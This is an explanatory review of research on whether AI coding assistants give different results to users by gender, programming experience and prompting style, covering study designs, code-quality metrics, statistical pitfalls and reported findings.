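# Do AI coding assistants treat users differently? Evidence on experience, gender and prompting style

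## What would it mean for a coding assistant to treat users unequally?

A coding assistant is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text and code to produce more on request) that people use to write, explain, fix or review code. In late 2026, people use these models in a few ways. In a chat window, the user types a question and copies the answer into a project. In a code editor, the assistant has access to the open file and proposes changes to it. An agent works more independently. The user sets a task, and the agent reads the project's files, edits them, runs the program and tries again if something fails. These categories overlap, since many editors now have built-in agents.

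Most professional programmers already use coding agents. In the survey of more than 15,000 professional developers behind JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026), 90% used agents at work at least weekly between May and July 2026, and 68% used them daily. Chatbots are still common too. Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site, surveyed more than 30,000 people for *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026). Among those who use AI, 66% work with coding agents and 63% with chatbots. JetBrains' figures leave out students and hobbyists, who may rely on this kind of help even more. With so many people using a handful of models, even a small difference in service could matter if it consistently affected the same group.

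People use the word "bias" for two problems with these tools. One is third-party bias, which is unfair treatment of people whom the output describes or judges. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) illustrates it with a function that picks team leads from a list of candidates. The biased version picks every male candidate, while the fair version picks everyone with a leadership score of at least 90. The bias harms the candidates, regardless of who asked for the code.

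User-side bias is a difference in how well a model serves its users based on a trait irrelevant to their requests. Suppose two programmers ask for a function that sorts invoices by date. One has mentioned being a woman, and her version crashes on an empty list while the other programmer's version works. Her code doesn't refer to gender, so a colleague reading it would see an ordinary bug. Detecting user-side bias therefore requires comparing the answers different users get, and repeating the comparison many times, because a model can answer the same person's request differently each time. In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, OpenAI's study of user names, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) distinguish fairness toward the user ("first-person") from fairness toward other people ("third-person"). Gupta, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Who You Are Can Change the Code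 You Get* that most earlier research on bias in generated code dealt with third parties.

### When a difference is help

Some differences in how an assistant treats users are welcome. Entezami and Endres (2026), in *Biased or Personalized?*, give the example of a user with little experience of a particular API, the set of commands through which one program uses another. An assistant with that information could add comments that explain each step. In their own experiment, models used less JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive, in the online shops they built for women, although everyone had made the same request. That difference is harder to defend, because nobody had asked for a simpler shop and being a woman is no reason to want one.

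There are reasonable arguments for and against adapting to who the user is. Eloundou and colleagues note that a name is an unreliable guide to a person's gender or ethnicity, which is a reason to ignore the name unless the task needs it, as in filling out a form. They also accept that adapting to demographic traits could make answers more useful on average in some contexts.

Experience is a difficult trait to assess because it can be relevant to one feature of an answer and irrelevant to another. A beginner may well want plainer code and a longer explanation, so a model that supplies both has adapted sensibly. But hardly any beginner wants code that fails its tests. Studies therefore need to assess the explanation, the structure of the code and its correctness separately.

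### Three situations that are easy to confuse

If women on a programming course ended up with worse programs than men, even though everyone used the same assistant, there would be at least three possible explanations. We could not tell from the final programs alone which was right.

The model may have given different answers to the same request because of who the user was. This is the simplest form of user-side bias, and an experimenter can look for it by keeping the request fixed and changing only the description of the user. Gupta and colleagues did this with 18 descriptions of a developer, which combined three nationalities, three genders and two levels of experience. They compared each with a neutral baseline, the same request with no information about the user.

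Or the students may have worded their requests differently. One writes "Write a function that checks passwords", and another writes "Could you maybe help me with a password check?" If the second student gets weaker code, a man who typed the same words might have got the same weak code. Whether to call this unfair depends partly on whether both requests include the same requirements. If they do, the polite request should get an equally good program. But if one omits the minimum password length, it is a different request. To isolate prompting style (how a request is worded, apart from its content), an experimenter has to keep the content fixed and vary the phrasing.

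It is also possible that everyone received equally good answers and some students got less out of them. A terse, correct solution is enough for someone who can read it and fit it into a larger program, but it may be nearly useless to someone who can't. *PersonaChatBench* (2026), a test of chat assistants on simulated users, scores the submitted program with tests and separately judges the help given in conversation. Its six simulated programmers have 31 specific needs between them, in areas such as explanation, documentation and code structure. It includes 46 of its 100 coding problems because, in trial runs with two models, the code passed its tests but left such a need unmet. Since the problems were selected this way, their share doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary use.

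The remedies differ as well. Removing personal details from the prompt might stop a model from reacting to identity, but it would not help a student whose phrasing leads to poor code, or one who cannot follow a good answer. A study that only compares the results of real women and real men cannot separate these three problems.

### How a user's traits reach the model

A language model gets information about a user only from its input, so a user's trait can affect the response only if something in that input reflects it. This can happen in several ways.

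A coding assistant can learn about a user most directly from a stated identity, which is a description of the user in words. For their experiment, Entezami and Endres wrote requests that open with a greeting, a name and an age, and then describe the website. Tool makers can also add a description of the user to the prompt without the user typing it each time.

A name alone is a weaker clue, though it may suggest gender, ethnicity or age. Users reveal their names without meaning to, for instance by pasting in a CV to edit. An agent that reads a whole project may find the authors' names in the files or the change history.

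Stored memory carries details from one conversation into the next. ChatGPT's memory feature can save a name or other facts, and its custom instructions let users write a standing profile of themselves. Eloundou and colleagues reported in 2024 that ChatGPT had access to the user's name in roughly 15% of chats. Memory also complicates experiments, because two people who send identical requests from their own accounts may in effect be sending different prompts.

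Wording can hint at a trait the user never mentions. In *Gendered Prompting and LLM Code Review*, Janzen, Eroglu and colleagues (2026) found that hedges, pronouns and indirect requests in real coding prompts give only a faint signal of the writer's gender.

Finally, the user's own code can contain clues about who wrote it. Programmers differ in how they name variables, write comments and lay out functions, and an assistant asked to fix or review a program receives all of this as input. When Janzen and colleagues sent participants' programs to AI reviewers, the prompt gave no information about the author's gender, so any clue to it had to come from the code.

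### How researchers measure the answers

The most common measure is the pass rate, the share of generated programs that pass all their tests. Researchers call it pass@1 when the model has one attempt at each problem. A program that fails even one test counts as a failure. The pass rate measures only whether a program works, so most studies add other scores.

The two Python functions below both check whether someone is at least 18, and they give the same answer for every age.

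```python
def is_adult(age):
    return age >= 18
```

```python
def is_adult(age):
    if age >= 18:
        return True
    else:
        return False
```

No test could separate them, yet the usual automatic measures do.

| Measure | One-line version | If/else version |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | pass | pass |
| Lines of code | 2 | 5 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 1 | 2 |
| Maintainability index | about 89 | about 80 |
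| Pylint score, if each draws one style message | 5.0 | 7.5 |

Cyclomatic complexity is the number of decisions in a piece of code plus one. Each "if" or loop adds one, but an "else" adds nothing because the decision was already counted at the "if". Lower numbers mean fewer paths to follow and test.

The maintainability index combines several counts into one score, and higher is meant to indicate code that is easier to change. The version that researchers in this field mostly use comes from Radon, a free tool for measuring Python code. Radon's *Introduction to Code Metrics* gives the formula as

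MI = 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171,

with a floor of zero. V is the "volume" of the code, which grows with the number of operators and values in it; G is cyclomatic complexity; L is the number of source lines; and C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians. The two functions have the same volume. Of the nine or so points between them, the extra decision accounts for about a tenth of a point and the three extra lines for all the rest. Comments have an even larger effect. By this formula, a single comment line would lift the if/else version from about 80 to just over 100 without altering what it does. So a model that writes more comments for one group of users can raise that group's score while the program underneath stays the same. Radon's own manual describes the index as "still a very experimental metric", and it seems wise to read small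 differences in it with that in mind.

Pylint, another free tool, checks Python code for likely errors and departures from style conventions. Its score starts at 10 and falls with the number of messages per statement, and an error lowers it five times as much as a warning or a style complaint, according to Pylint's *Standard Checkers*. Each fault therefore lowers the score of a short program more than that of a long one. If each function above drew one message, for a missing description of its purpose, the shorter function, with two statements, would score 5 and the longer, with four, would score 7.5. The Pylint score would then rank the two functions in the opposite order from the maintainability index.

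Two further measures rest on judgement. An AI reviewer is a language model asked to approve code or request changes, and its approval rate is the share of submissions it approves. Janzen and colleagues' reviewers had to give a single verdict on whether the code was correct, readable and maintainable. User satisfaction is how people rate the answers they received. These ratings reflect things that no tool measures, such as whether an explanation made sense, but they are a poor way to detect unequal treatment because users rarely see what the assistant gave anyone else.

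### P-values, effect sizes and multiple comparisons

Suppose a model solves 68 of 100 problems for one group of users and 64 of 100 for another. A p-value is the probability of getting a gap at least this large if the model served both groups equally well. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant when the p-value is under 0.05. Here it is about 0.55, so chance alone would produce such a gap more often than not. With 10,000 problems per group and the same percentages, the p-value would be far below one in a million.

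An effect size measures how large a difference is, not how unlikely it is to be due to chance. In both versions of the example, it is four percentage points. A very large experiment can easily find a statistically significant difference that is too small for any user to notice. Some studies report an odds ratio instead, which compares the odds of success in the two groups and equals 1 when there is no difference. For scores such as the maintainability index, Gupta and colleagues use Cliff's delta, which runs from −1 to 1 and shows how consistently one group's scores exceed the other's. A value of 0 means neither group tends to score higher, and they treat anything between −0.147 and 0.147 as negligible.

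Correction for multiple comparisons is needed because a researcher who runs enough tests will eventually find a difference by chance. Gupta and colleagues compared 18 descriptions of users with one baseline. If the model had treated everyone alike and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm at the 0.05 level would have been about 60%. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 18 comparisons needs a p-value below about 0.0028. This makes false alarms rarer but also means missing some small, real differences.

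## Do women and men get different results from coding assistants?

No study of real users has clearly shown that women and men get different results from coding assistants. In two experiments, researchers gave women and men the same programming tasks and tested the finished programs. Neither group did significantly better, but both experiments were small enough that they could have missed a moderate gap. In some surveys, women rate coding assistants as less useful than men do, but these ratings don't establish whether the women also received worse code.

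### Do they word their requests differently?

Janzen and colleagues began by collecting 90 existing conversations with language models about Python code, which 30 students and scientific staff submitted between May and September 2025. The conversations contained 753 prompts. Fifteen contributors were men and 13 were women. The researchers excluded the remaining two, who had other gender identities, because one or two people cannot represent a group. These 28 people wrote 746 prompts. Women wrote 464 of them, but one woman wrote 260. To keep her prompts from dominating the women's results, the researchers merged each person's prompts into a single text and compared the 13 women's texts with the 15 men's.

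Women and men wrote prompts of similar length, with similar spelling and punctuation. Women used more personal pronouns and more hedges, particularly modal verbs. Their most frequent word pair was "can you", at 1.38 times per 100 words, which was not among the men's top three. Men's requests were somewhat more direct, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.051). Their styles still overlapped, since both groups mostly made requests indirectly, as questions.

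Some of these differences are also less certain than they appear. The paper gives a p-value of 0.03 for pronouns, which matches a one-sided test (one that checks for a difference only in the predicted direction). A two-sided test on the same figures gives about 0.06. The men were more likely to have work experience and to use language models every day, while more of the women were still students. Janzen and colleagues suspect that experience may account for much of the variation in wording, and 28 people are too few to separate its effect from that of gender.

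The researchers trained RoBERTa, a small language model often used to classify text, to predict a user's gender from wording like this. On people whose prompts were not in the training data, it reached an F1 score of about 0.60. F1 combines how often the predictions are right with how many members of each group the model finds, and a perfect score is 1. On 79 prompts from the researchers' next study, the model was right 62% of the time. Men wrote 46 of those prompts, so always answering "man" would have been right 58% of the time, or on about three fewer prompts.

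Some of the clues the model used had little to do with gender. "Thanks" and "please" were signs of a woman, which is at least plausible. But "hashtags" was one of the strongest signs of a man, even though everyone in that later study had been asked to repair a program that checks hashtags. The result suggests that wording alone gives commercial assistants little information about a user's gender, but it doesn't rule out that they pick up on it, since a larger model might do better.

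Women and men reported similar satisfaction with the answers. Janzen and colleagues also sent 34 of the prompts to seven models, three times each, and scored the resulting code with Pylint and Radon. They found no difference by gender, or between direct and indirect requests. Longer prompts tended to produce longer code with more comments, but not better code. The researchers could not measure correctness because the contributors had asked for different things, often vaguely, so there was no common set of tests to run.

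### Do they end up with different programs?

In their second study, Janzen and colleagues gave the same tasks to 59 people with programming experience in European countries. They recruited participants through universities and Prolific, a site that pays people to take part in research. About three quarters were employed developers. Each participant chose which assistant to use.

One task was to write a function that sorts a list of passwords into valid and invalid. The researchers gave the instructions as an audio recording so that participants couldn't paste them into the assistant. The other task was to repair a faulty function that counts valid and invalid hashtags, using a single example of the correct output as a guide. Participants produced 97 usable programs.

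| Average result | Women (39 programs) | Men (58 programs) |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate | 38.5% | 43.1% |
| Lines of code | 25.7 | 25.9 |
| Pylint score | 6.91 | 6.78 |
| Maintainability index | 84.2 | 81.3 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 6.61 | 7.58 |

None of these differences is statistically significant. For the pass rate, the p-values were 0.62 on the password task and 0.70 on the hashtag task. This is only weak evidence that the pass rates are equal, because with so few programs (15 of 39 passed in one group and 25 of 58 in the other) the true gap could be large in either direction. A 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of gaps that fit the data, runs from a 15-point lead for women to a 25-point lead for men. Even this interval is too narrow, because it treats two programs by the same person as independent.

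The study's design also adds noise. Participants who chose a stronger model had an advantage unrelated to their gender. Anyone who forgot one of the password rules, which were given aloud, would have sent the assistant an incomplete request, so a failed test might reflect the participant's memory more than the assistant's performance.

The paper is also inconsistent about how many programs women and men wrote. Its table of statistical tests lists 58 by women and 39 by men, but an appendix gives the numbers used above, 39 by women and 58 by men. The numbers appear to be swapped in the table, since most participants were men and the counts of AI reviews match the appendix. Eleven models reviewed each program, and the paper reports 429 reviews of women's code (11 × 39) and 638 of men's (11 × 58). The models approved women's programs more often, although those programs were no more likely to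 pass their tests.

It is also unclear how many women took part. According to the paper, 26.5% of participants were women, which would be about 16 of the 59. With two tasks each, 16 women could have produced at most 32 programs, fewer than the 39 reported. The percentages would fit 13 women and 36 men exactly, so they may describe only 49 of the participants.

*Toward Inclusive AI-Driven Development* (Basha, Beschastnikh and colleagues, 2026) reports a better-controlled experiment that compared an assistant with ordinary web search. The comparison matters because women and men might differ on a programming task even without AI. The 39 participants, 19 women and 20 men, were senior undergraduates and graduate students in computing or related fields who all knew some Python and had used coding assistants before. The team published its plan in July 2025, before publishing the results in May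 2026, which left less room to pick out convenient findings.

Each participant wrote two Python programs, a scraper that collects details of upcoming film events from a web page and a folder monitor that records changes to a folder's files. They used Windsurf, an assistant built into a code editor, for one program and could use anything on the web except AI for the other. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and tools, and chose problems that the assistant could help with but not reliably solve alone.

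After each task, participants rated their cognitive load, or mental effort, from 1 to 9. The questionnaire separated the difficulty of the task, the effort caused by the tool or surroundings, and the effort of understanding the material. Women and men did not differ significantly on any of the three. For example, effort caused by the tool averaged 2.74 for women and 3.03 for men with the assistant, compared with 3.79 and 4.82 with the web. Both groups reported less mental effort with the assistant. The paper's abstract describes this reduction as not significant, but the analysis gives p-values of 0.025 for task difficulty and below 0.001 for effort caused by the tool.

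The researchers then ran the programs against basic tests taken from the task instructions.

| Task and tool | Basic tests passed, women | Basic tests passed, men | Minutes, women | Minutes, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scraper, assistant | 57% | 80% | 46 | 61 |
| Scraper, web | 33% | 40% | 86 | 61 |
| Folder monitor, assistant | 58% | 43% | 51 | 40 |
| Folder monitor, web | 36% | 58% | 39 | 54 |

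Gender had no significant effect on correctness (p = 0.52) or on time. The largest gap in correctness, on the scraper with the assistant, shows how much these averages depend on a few people. The average and spread of those scores are consistent with four of seven women and eight of ten men writing a working program. One more success among the women would have raised their figure from 57% to 71%. On the folder monitor, women using the assistant did better than men.

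A second, harder set of tests covered unusual inputs, such as empty values. The paper reports identical statistical results for the basic and harder tests, to the third decimal place, even though the underlying scores differ, so at least one set of results must be wrong. The abstract also reports better results with the assistant on the harder tests, but the analysis showed no significant effect (p = 0.65). These errors make the statistical models hard to rely on, but the average scores show no consistent advantage for either gender when using the assistant.

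Women and men also used the assistant in much the same way. They sent about 12 prompts each, and the assistant wrote roughly 61% of their final code. In the screen recordings, both women and men pasted in whole programs, ran them and asked for another version when something failed. The researchers had expected women to experiment less, based on earlier studies of programming tools. They estimate that men inserted AI-generated code about six times as often as women, but report no significant gender difference in any of these behaviours.

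Both research teams suggest that assistants may even out differences between women and men, but there is little evidence for this yet. Janzen and colleagues had no group working without an assistant, so they could not tell whether a gap existed without one. In the experiment by Basha and colleagues, men's average score on the basic tests was roughly 3 points higher than women's with the assistant and 15 points higher with the web. We would expect this if the assistant helped women more, but the web gap comes from 19 women and 20 men, and the analysis found no significant gender difference.

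Another experiment, *Bridging GenAI policy and practice* (2026), tested brief instruction for students in an introductory programming course on asking AI for help with learning rather than for finished answers. Among students who received only a short reminder, women and non-binary students improved by 4.6 percentage points and men by 9.3, but this difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.38). The only gender effect that initially looked promising was not significant after correction for multiple tests.

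### The same program can take more work

Two people may write equally good programs even if one had to work much harder. In *Cognitive Inclusivity in AI Coding Assistants*, Kerr, Parasrampuria and colleagues (2026) looked for this extra effort in using GitHub Copilot, which suggests code in the editor and answers questions in a chat panel. They used GenderMag, a method for checking whether software suits people who solve problems in different ways.

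The GenderMag method describes users by their motivation, their confidence with technology, how they take in information, how they learn and how they feel about risk. Two fictional characters mark the ends of each scale. Abi reads thoroughly before acting, learns step by step, avoids risk and blames herself when something goes wrong. Tim skims, tinkers, takes risks and blames the tool. The name refers to gender because earlier research often found differences in these styles between women and men as groups, but most individuals combine traits of both characters.

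In July and August 2025, 20 students at the University of Auckland, seven women and 13 men, spent 40 minutes coding in Java with Copilot. They wrote an algorithm, fixed bugs and tidied up an overlong function while thinking aloud. The researchers had already scored each student on the five scales using a questionnaire. They divided the group at the median of each scale, so the same student could count as Abi-like in attitude to risk and Tim-like in learning style.

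Kerr and colleagues compared these styles and give no results by gender, so we cannot tell from the study whether women ran into more barriers than men. A man who avoids risk belongs with the Abi-like participants, and a woman who likes to tinker belongs with the Tim-like ones. Style is more useful to designers than gender because it describes what users need, such as seeing the reasons for a change before they accept it.

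The researchers found five barriers:

| Barrier in Copilot | Who had difficulty | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| The reasons for a suggestion are hard to get at | People who read thoroughly | Switched between the code and long explanations in the chat panel |
| Checking a suggestion usually means accepting it first | Cautious people and step-by-step learners | Asked again, declined, or accepted while still unsure |
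| Suggestions help to finish the task more than to learn from it | People motivated by exploring | Compared the code with their own reasoning, without support |
| Features are hard to find | Less confident people | Needed help and often blamed themselves |
| Whole solutions arrive while people are still working | Less confident and more confident people | The less confident dropped their own plans and felt guilty; the more confident became frustrated |

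Participants differed in how they came to trust code. One who preferred to skim was "pretty confident" in code once it passed the tests. Another, who liked to read everything, saw the tests pass and said, "I'm not sure if I trust it." Both might submit the same code, but the second would spend longer on it.

These findings are best treated as a list of things to check. The researchers compared 18 themes across the five scales, making 90 combinations, and found relevant differences in 15. They identified these differences by reading transcripts and did not test statistically whether they could be due to chance. Some differences are also almost built into the questionnaire, since people who say they read thoroughly probably do. Kerr and colleagues recognise this and counted a difference only where Copilot's design turned it into extra work. They did not compare how well the two groups completed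 the tasks. None of the current assistants they reviewed in October 2026 explained a suggestion where it appeared in the code or let users evaluate it before accepting it.

### Do women find coding assistants less useful?

The clearest gap in ratings comes from a software engineering course at a large US university. *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (Rani, Munnangi and colleagues, 2026) surveyed students who had just spent up to a week adding a feature to an existing program. The students had seen a demonstration of Copilot and could use it as they liked. The analysis covered 179 of them, including 130 men and 47 women.

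On a scale from 1 to 5, men rated the usefulness of AI coding assistants at 3.76 on average and women at 3.23 (p = 0.002). Of the roughly two dozen comparisons Rani and colleagues made between women and men, this one is the most likely to remain significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The effect was small by the usual conventions, and the ratings were of coding assistants in general, not the help students received on this assignment.

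Students' ratings of individual Copilot features on the assignment were more mixed. Men rated code generation higher than women did (3.91 against 3.63), but women rated code explanation higher (3.72 against 3.19). Women's lead on explanation is as large as men's lead on assistants in general. Women also reported using autofill, which completes a line as one types, more than men did. The paper reports that women found it more useful too, but the figures it gives are the same as those for use and do not fit the overall usefulness rating of 2.62, so they are probably a copying error.

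*Who Benefits from AI-Assisted Programming?* (Tadimalla and Maher, 2026) looked at gender and race together. About 50 students, most in their second or third semester at a US university, solved Java problems about loops and arrays with the help of GPT-3.5, a model far weaker than current ones. They took a quiz before and after, then answered questions about the experience. The researchers grouped them by gender and by whether they belonged to a minority underrepresented in computing.

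Outside the underrepresented group, men averaged 3.9 out of 5 on task understanding and women averaged 2.8. The women's average comes from only seven people, whose scores ranged from 1.2 to 4.2. Within the underrepresented group, the averages were much closer, at 3.76 for men and 3.56 for women. Quiz gains hardly differed by gender. In the underrepresented group, women improved by 0.26 and men by 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1. Participants outside the group barely improved, perhaps because they already knew the material. Since nobody took the quiz after working without AI, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the chatbot.

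Attitudes did not show a clear gender split either. Women were slightly more likely than men to say that the experience motivated them to keep learning to program (averaging 3.59 and 3.35 out of 5), while men expressed more concern about AI in classrooms and at work. Tadimalla and Maher counted Asian women as underrepresented but not Asian men, so comparing women and men within either group partly means comparing different ethnic mixes.

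### Why ratings and results can differ

The simplest possibility is that the ratings and the results come from different people. Rani and colleagues did not collect their students' performance on the assignment, so we don't know whether the women in that course ended up with worse code. The experiments that tested code involved other people, tasks and tools.

Even the same person's rating of a tool can change when their results don't, because people judge a tool partly by what they expected, what they could have done alone and what they wanted from it. A student who could have written a program in ten minutes may see little use in an assistant that writes it in one. In the experiment by Basha and colleagues, participants reported less effort with the assistant but did not write significantly better programs or finish significantly sooner. Trust may not match perceived accuracy either. For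 *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust*, Gaba, Wall and colleagues (2025) interviewed 25 women, men and non-binary or transgender people about ChatGPT, though not about coding in particular. The groups had similar views of its accuracy, but men reported more trust in it.

Rani and colleagues think the gap in their survey may reflect differences in experience. The women in the course reported less familiarity with language models than the men (2.15 against 2.52), although the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.059). Other surveys give some support for this explanation. Among the German secondary school students in *Learning to Program Alongside AI* (2026), boys had taught themselves more programming than girls and tended to try more AI tools. In *A survey of generative AI adoption and perceived productivity among scientists* (2025), women used AI for programming somewhat less than men (p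 = 0.021), but the overall test for gender was not significant (p = 0.069).

If unfamiliarity explains the gap, it should shrink when women are compared with men who have the same amount of experience. Rani and colleagues do not report this comparison. Their results also suggest that unfamiliarity is not the only cause, because it would not obviously lead women to rate code explanation more highly than men did. Some students may have taken "AI coding assistant" to mean mainly a tool that writes code. Those who cared more about explanations would then have rated the assistant lower, even if they were satisfied with the explanations they got.

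Language and schooling may matter as well. *Trust in AI among Middle Eastern CS Students* (2026) reports a large gender gap in Saudi Arabia, where women rated the benefits of AI for learning to program lower than men did on most questions. The widest gap, 0.85 points, was on whether AI helped them complete programming tasks. Saudi women also reported more difficulty with English when they used AI. In Jordan, where women and men study together, their ratings were nearly identical, which suggests that the gap isn't universal. But the countries differ in many ways, so the comparison can't show whether language, separate education or something else produced the Saudi gap.

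Women may be judged more harshly than men for using AI. In *Research: The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work* (2025), 1,026 engineers assessed the same Python code. Those who believed that its author had used AI rated the author's competence 9% lower on average. According to Dataconomy (2025), the competence rating fell by 0.83 points on an 11-point scale when the author was a woman and 0.41 when the author was a man, while ratings of the code hardly changed. In Fortune (2026), the business professor Rembrand Koning suggested that women might worry that others would think they had "cheated" by using ChatGPT.

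A penalty like this could well make women more reluctant to use an assistant at work. It less convincingly explains low ratings in a research survey, where no colleague is watching. Women also disagree about what counts as cheating. When Tadimalla and Maher asked their students whether their own use of the chatbot was cheating, women from underrepresented groups expressed the most concern and the other women expressed the least.

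## Do beginners and people with less English get worse help?

Beginners tend to get worse results from coding assistants than experienced programmers do, mainly because their requests leave out details the program needs. This would happen even if the model treated everyone alike. In 2024, researchers using quiz questions rather than programming tasks found that language models also gave worse answers when the user was described as less educated or less fluent in English. Results for requests written in other languages vary by model and task, and writing in English doesn't always work better.

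### How a missing detail becomes a bug

*Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes a student who had to get a model to write a function that adds up a grocery bill. The student could see the function's name, its inputs and three examples of correct answers. In one example, six eggs at 0.99 each, one milk at 1.49 and two loaves of bread at 3.50 each came to 15.44 with 7% sales tax. The model received the name, the inputs and the student's description, but not the examples.

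The student told the model to multiply the second and third items in each entry (the quantity and the price), add up the results and multiply the total by one plus the tax rate. A model could reasonably turn that into this:

```python
def total_bill(grocery_list, sales_tax):
    total = 0
    for item in grocery_list:
        total += item[1] * item[2]
    return total * (1 + sales_tax)
```

For the shopping list above, this function returns 15.4401 instead of 15.44 because the student had not mentioned rounding. After seeing a failed test, the student added a sentence about shortening the result to two decimal places, and the new code passed.

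Another student also left out the rounding and never noticed. This student first made a trivial change to the description, then added unnecessary detail about the shopping list. The next attempt supplied a different missing detail but still didn't mention rounding. The student then gave up, although one more sentence about rounding would have produced a working program.

An imprecise word can cause similar trouble. Some students wrote "print" when they meant "return". Printing displays a value on the screen, while returning passes it back to the rest of the program. If the model follows the request literally, the function may display 15.44 but return nothing, and every test fails. A beginner who runs it and sees the right number could easily think it works.

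### What beginners achieved in 2023

The grocery problem comes from a larger experiment in *How Beginning Programmers and Code LLMs (Mis)read Each Other* (Nguyen, Babe and colleagues, 2024). In 2023, the researchers recruited 120 students from three selective US institutions. All had taken one introductory programming course and had not completed another. Each student tried eight of 48 problems, which the researchers had adapted mostly from the students' own courses. The students saw only examples of inputs and outputs, so they had no written description to copy. The software tested each generated program automatically, so students didn't have to judge the code.

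The model was Codex, an early OpenAI model for writing code. On average, students eventually solved 57% of their problems, but only 24% of their attempts worked. One student needed 32 attempts to solve a single problem. In 70 of the 340 cases where students gave up, they had changed the description and Codex had returned the same program.

Because a good prompt can fail by chance, the researchers also ran the students' prompts repeatedly through a second model, StarCoder. Prompts from students who had programmed only in the introductory course produced working code 17% of the time, against 24% for those with other programming experience (p = 0.02). Students who were the first in their family to go to college also did worse than the rest (17% against 23%, p = 0.04). But the researchers compared students on seven background factors, and neither difference would remain significant after a Bonferroni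 correction for multiple comparisons.

All of these students were near-beginners, so the experiment could not compare them with experienced programmers. In the pilot study, the 19 participants had all taken more than one computing course, and they solved about 69% of their problems. This gives only a hint of how more experienced students compare, because the group was small and the researchers changed one problem afterwards.

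### Missing information or the wrong words?

Many of the students thought vocabulary was important, and in interviews 46 of them guessed that the model worked by picking out keywords. If they were right, teaching beginners the proper terms would help, and it would be fair to say that the model disadvantaged people for sounding like beginners.

Lucchetti and colleagues tested this idea on prompts by 80 students from the experiment. For 12 common programming concepts, such as lists and loops, they replaced the students' words with alternatives. They ran the original and altered prompts through two versions of Llama 3.1, a newer model from Meta. Replacing loose terms with standard ones didn't reliably improve the results, but replacing standard terms with loose ones sometimes made them worse, especially when the new word meant something else in programming, such as "set" used for a list.

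For the study, experienced teachers also listed the details needed for each problem, which the paper calls clues, and marked which ones the prompts contained. Students' final prompts succeeded 86% of the time when they contained every clue and 40% of the time when at least one was missing.

The word-swapping test is the stronger evidence about cause, because it changed the wording and kept the rest of the prompt the same. The comparison of clues is weaker because students who included every detail may have written better prompts in other ways too. The teachers had also drawn up their lists partly by looking at successful prompts, which makes a strong link more likely. Still, the way students got stuck fits the explanation. In some attempts, students got into a loop, editing a description and ending up with the same wrong result as before. Only 30% of those attempts eventually succeeded, compared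 with 72% of attempts without a loop. In 33 of the 44 attempts that escaped a loop, students did so by adding a clue or more detail about an existing one.

### Can beginners tell when the code is wrong?

Ordinary users rarely have tests ready, so they often have to read the code to check whether it does what they want. Zi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *I Would Have Written My Code Differently*, studied how well 32 students from introductory programming courses could do this. The students read a description of a function and predicted its output for three inputs. They then read code that a model had generated for the same problem and predicted what it would return, which could differ from what the description called for if the code had a bug.

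Students succeeded on 32.5% of the 160 tasks. The researchers chose equal numbers of correct and incorrect programs, so the students probably saw more faulty code than they would in everyday use. But that mix doesn't explain why they found it so hard to work out what the code did. They struggled partly because some of the Python was unfamiliar, and some students trusted the code too readily. Students who had grown up without English also had more trouble understanding the written descriptions.

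How familiar code looks to beginners can depend on what their course covered. In the experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, the model sometimes used a list comprehension, a compact way to build a list in Python. Wellesley College taught this in its introductory course, and its students rated such code as similar to what they would write 61% of the time. At Oberlin College, which didn't teach it, students did so 38% of the time. The same correct answer can therefore be easier for some beginners to check than for others.

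### Have newer models closed the gap?

Newer models are much better at turning a complete description into working code, and they may also fill some gaps correctly. A current model might well round a grocery bill to two decimal places without being asked, because prices are normally written that way. But some choices depend on facts that only the user knows. One shop may round the tax on each item, while another rounds only the total. Both methods give 15.44 for the shopping list above and agree on the student's other two examples, so all three tests would pass even if the model had chosen the wrong method for that shop. An experienced programmer is more likely to notice that someone has to choose the rounding method.

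Recent studies suggest that skill still affects what people get from an assistant. Tran, Marwan and Price (2026), in *Teaching Prompt-Based Programming with LLMs*, gave 55 students from an introductory engineering course eight small problems in the same input-and-output format. Before any teaching, the students solved about 3.7 on average, counting partly correct programs, though the 15-minute limit may have kept scores down. Students whose programming experience was one standard deviation above average tended to solve 0.56 more problems than students with average experience (p = 0.021).

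The researchers then taught half of the groups to state a function's input, its output and how one becomes the other, and to add an example. After this 45-minute lesson, students solved 0.87 more problems than before. Students who had a lesson on reading code instead improved by 0.11. The difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056), and the prompting group had also practised on the type of problem used in the test. The result is promising, but it doesn't establish that a single lesson can make up for a lack of experience. The paper doesn't name the model, so we can't tell how the students would have done with a stronger one.

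*Computer Science Achievement and Writing Skills Predict Vibe Coding Proficiency* (Thorgeirsson, Weidmann and Su, 2026) provides better evidence because it has a larger sample, a known model and an analysis plan published in advance. "Vibe coding" means building software by describing it to a model without reading the code. In the experiment, 100 university students in Zurich tried out small web applications and then had to recreate or extend them by instructing Claude Sonnet 4, a model from May 2025. The students could see the resulting application but not its code.

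Students who scored higher on a computer science test built better applications (r = 0.39, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). Writing skill, measured with a short essay, was also linked to better applications, but less strongly (r = 0.29). Together, the two scores accounted for about a fifth of the variation in results. After the researchers took general reasoning ability into account, the link with computer science remained, but the link with writing weakened and was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.066).

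Nobody could see the code, so the stronger students could not have done better by reading it. They may have been better at breaking an application into parts or at describing what it should do. An expert who graded the prompts without seeing the results tended to give higher marks to students who built better applications (r = 0.48). Students who used language models more often did slightly worse. All participants had completed an introductory computer science course and had advanced English, so the study left out complete beginners and people who struggle with the language. The differences could be larger in a more varied group.

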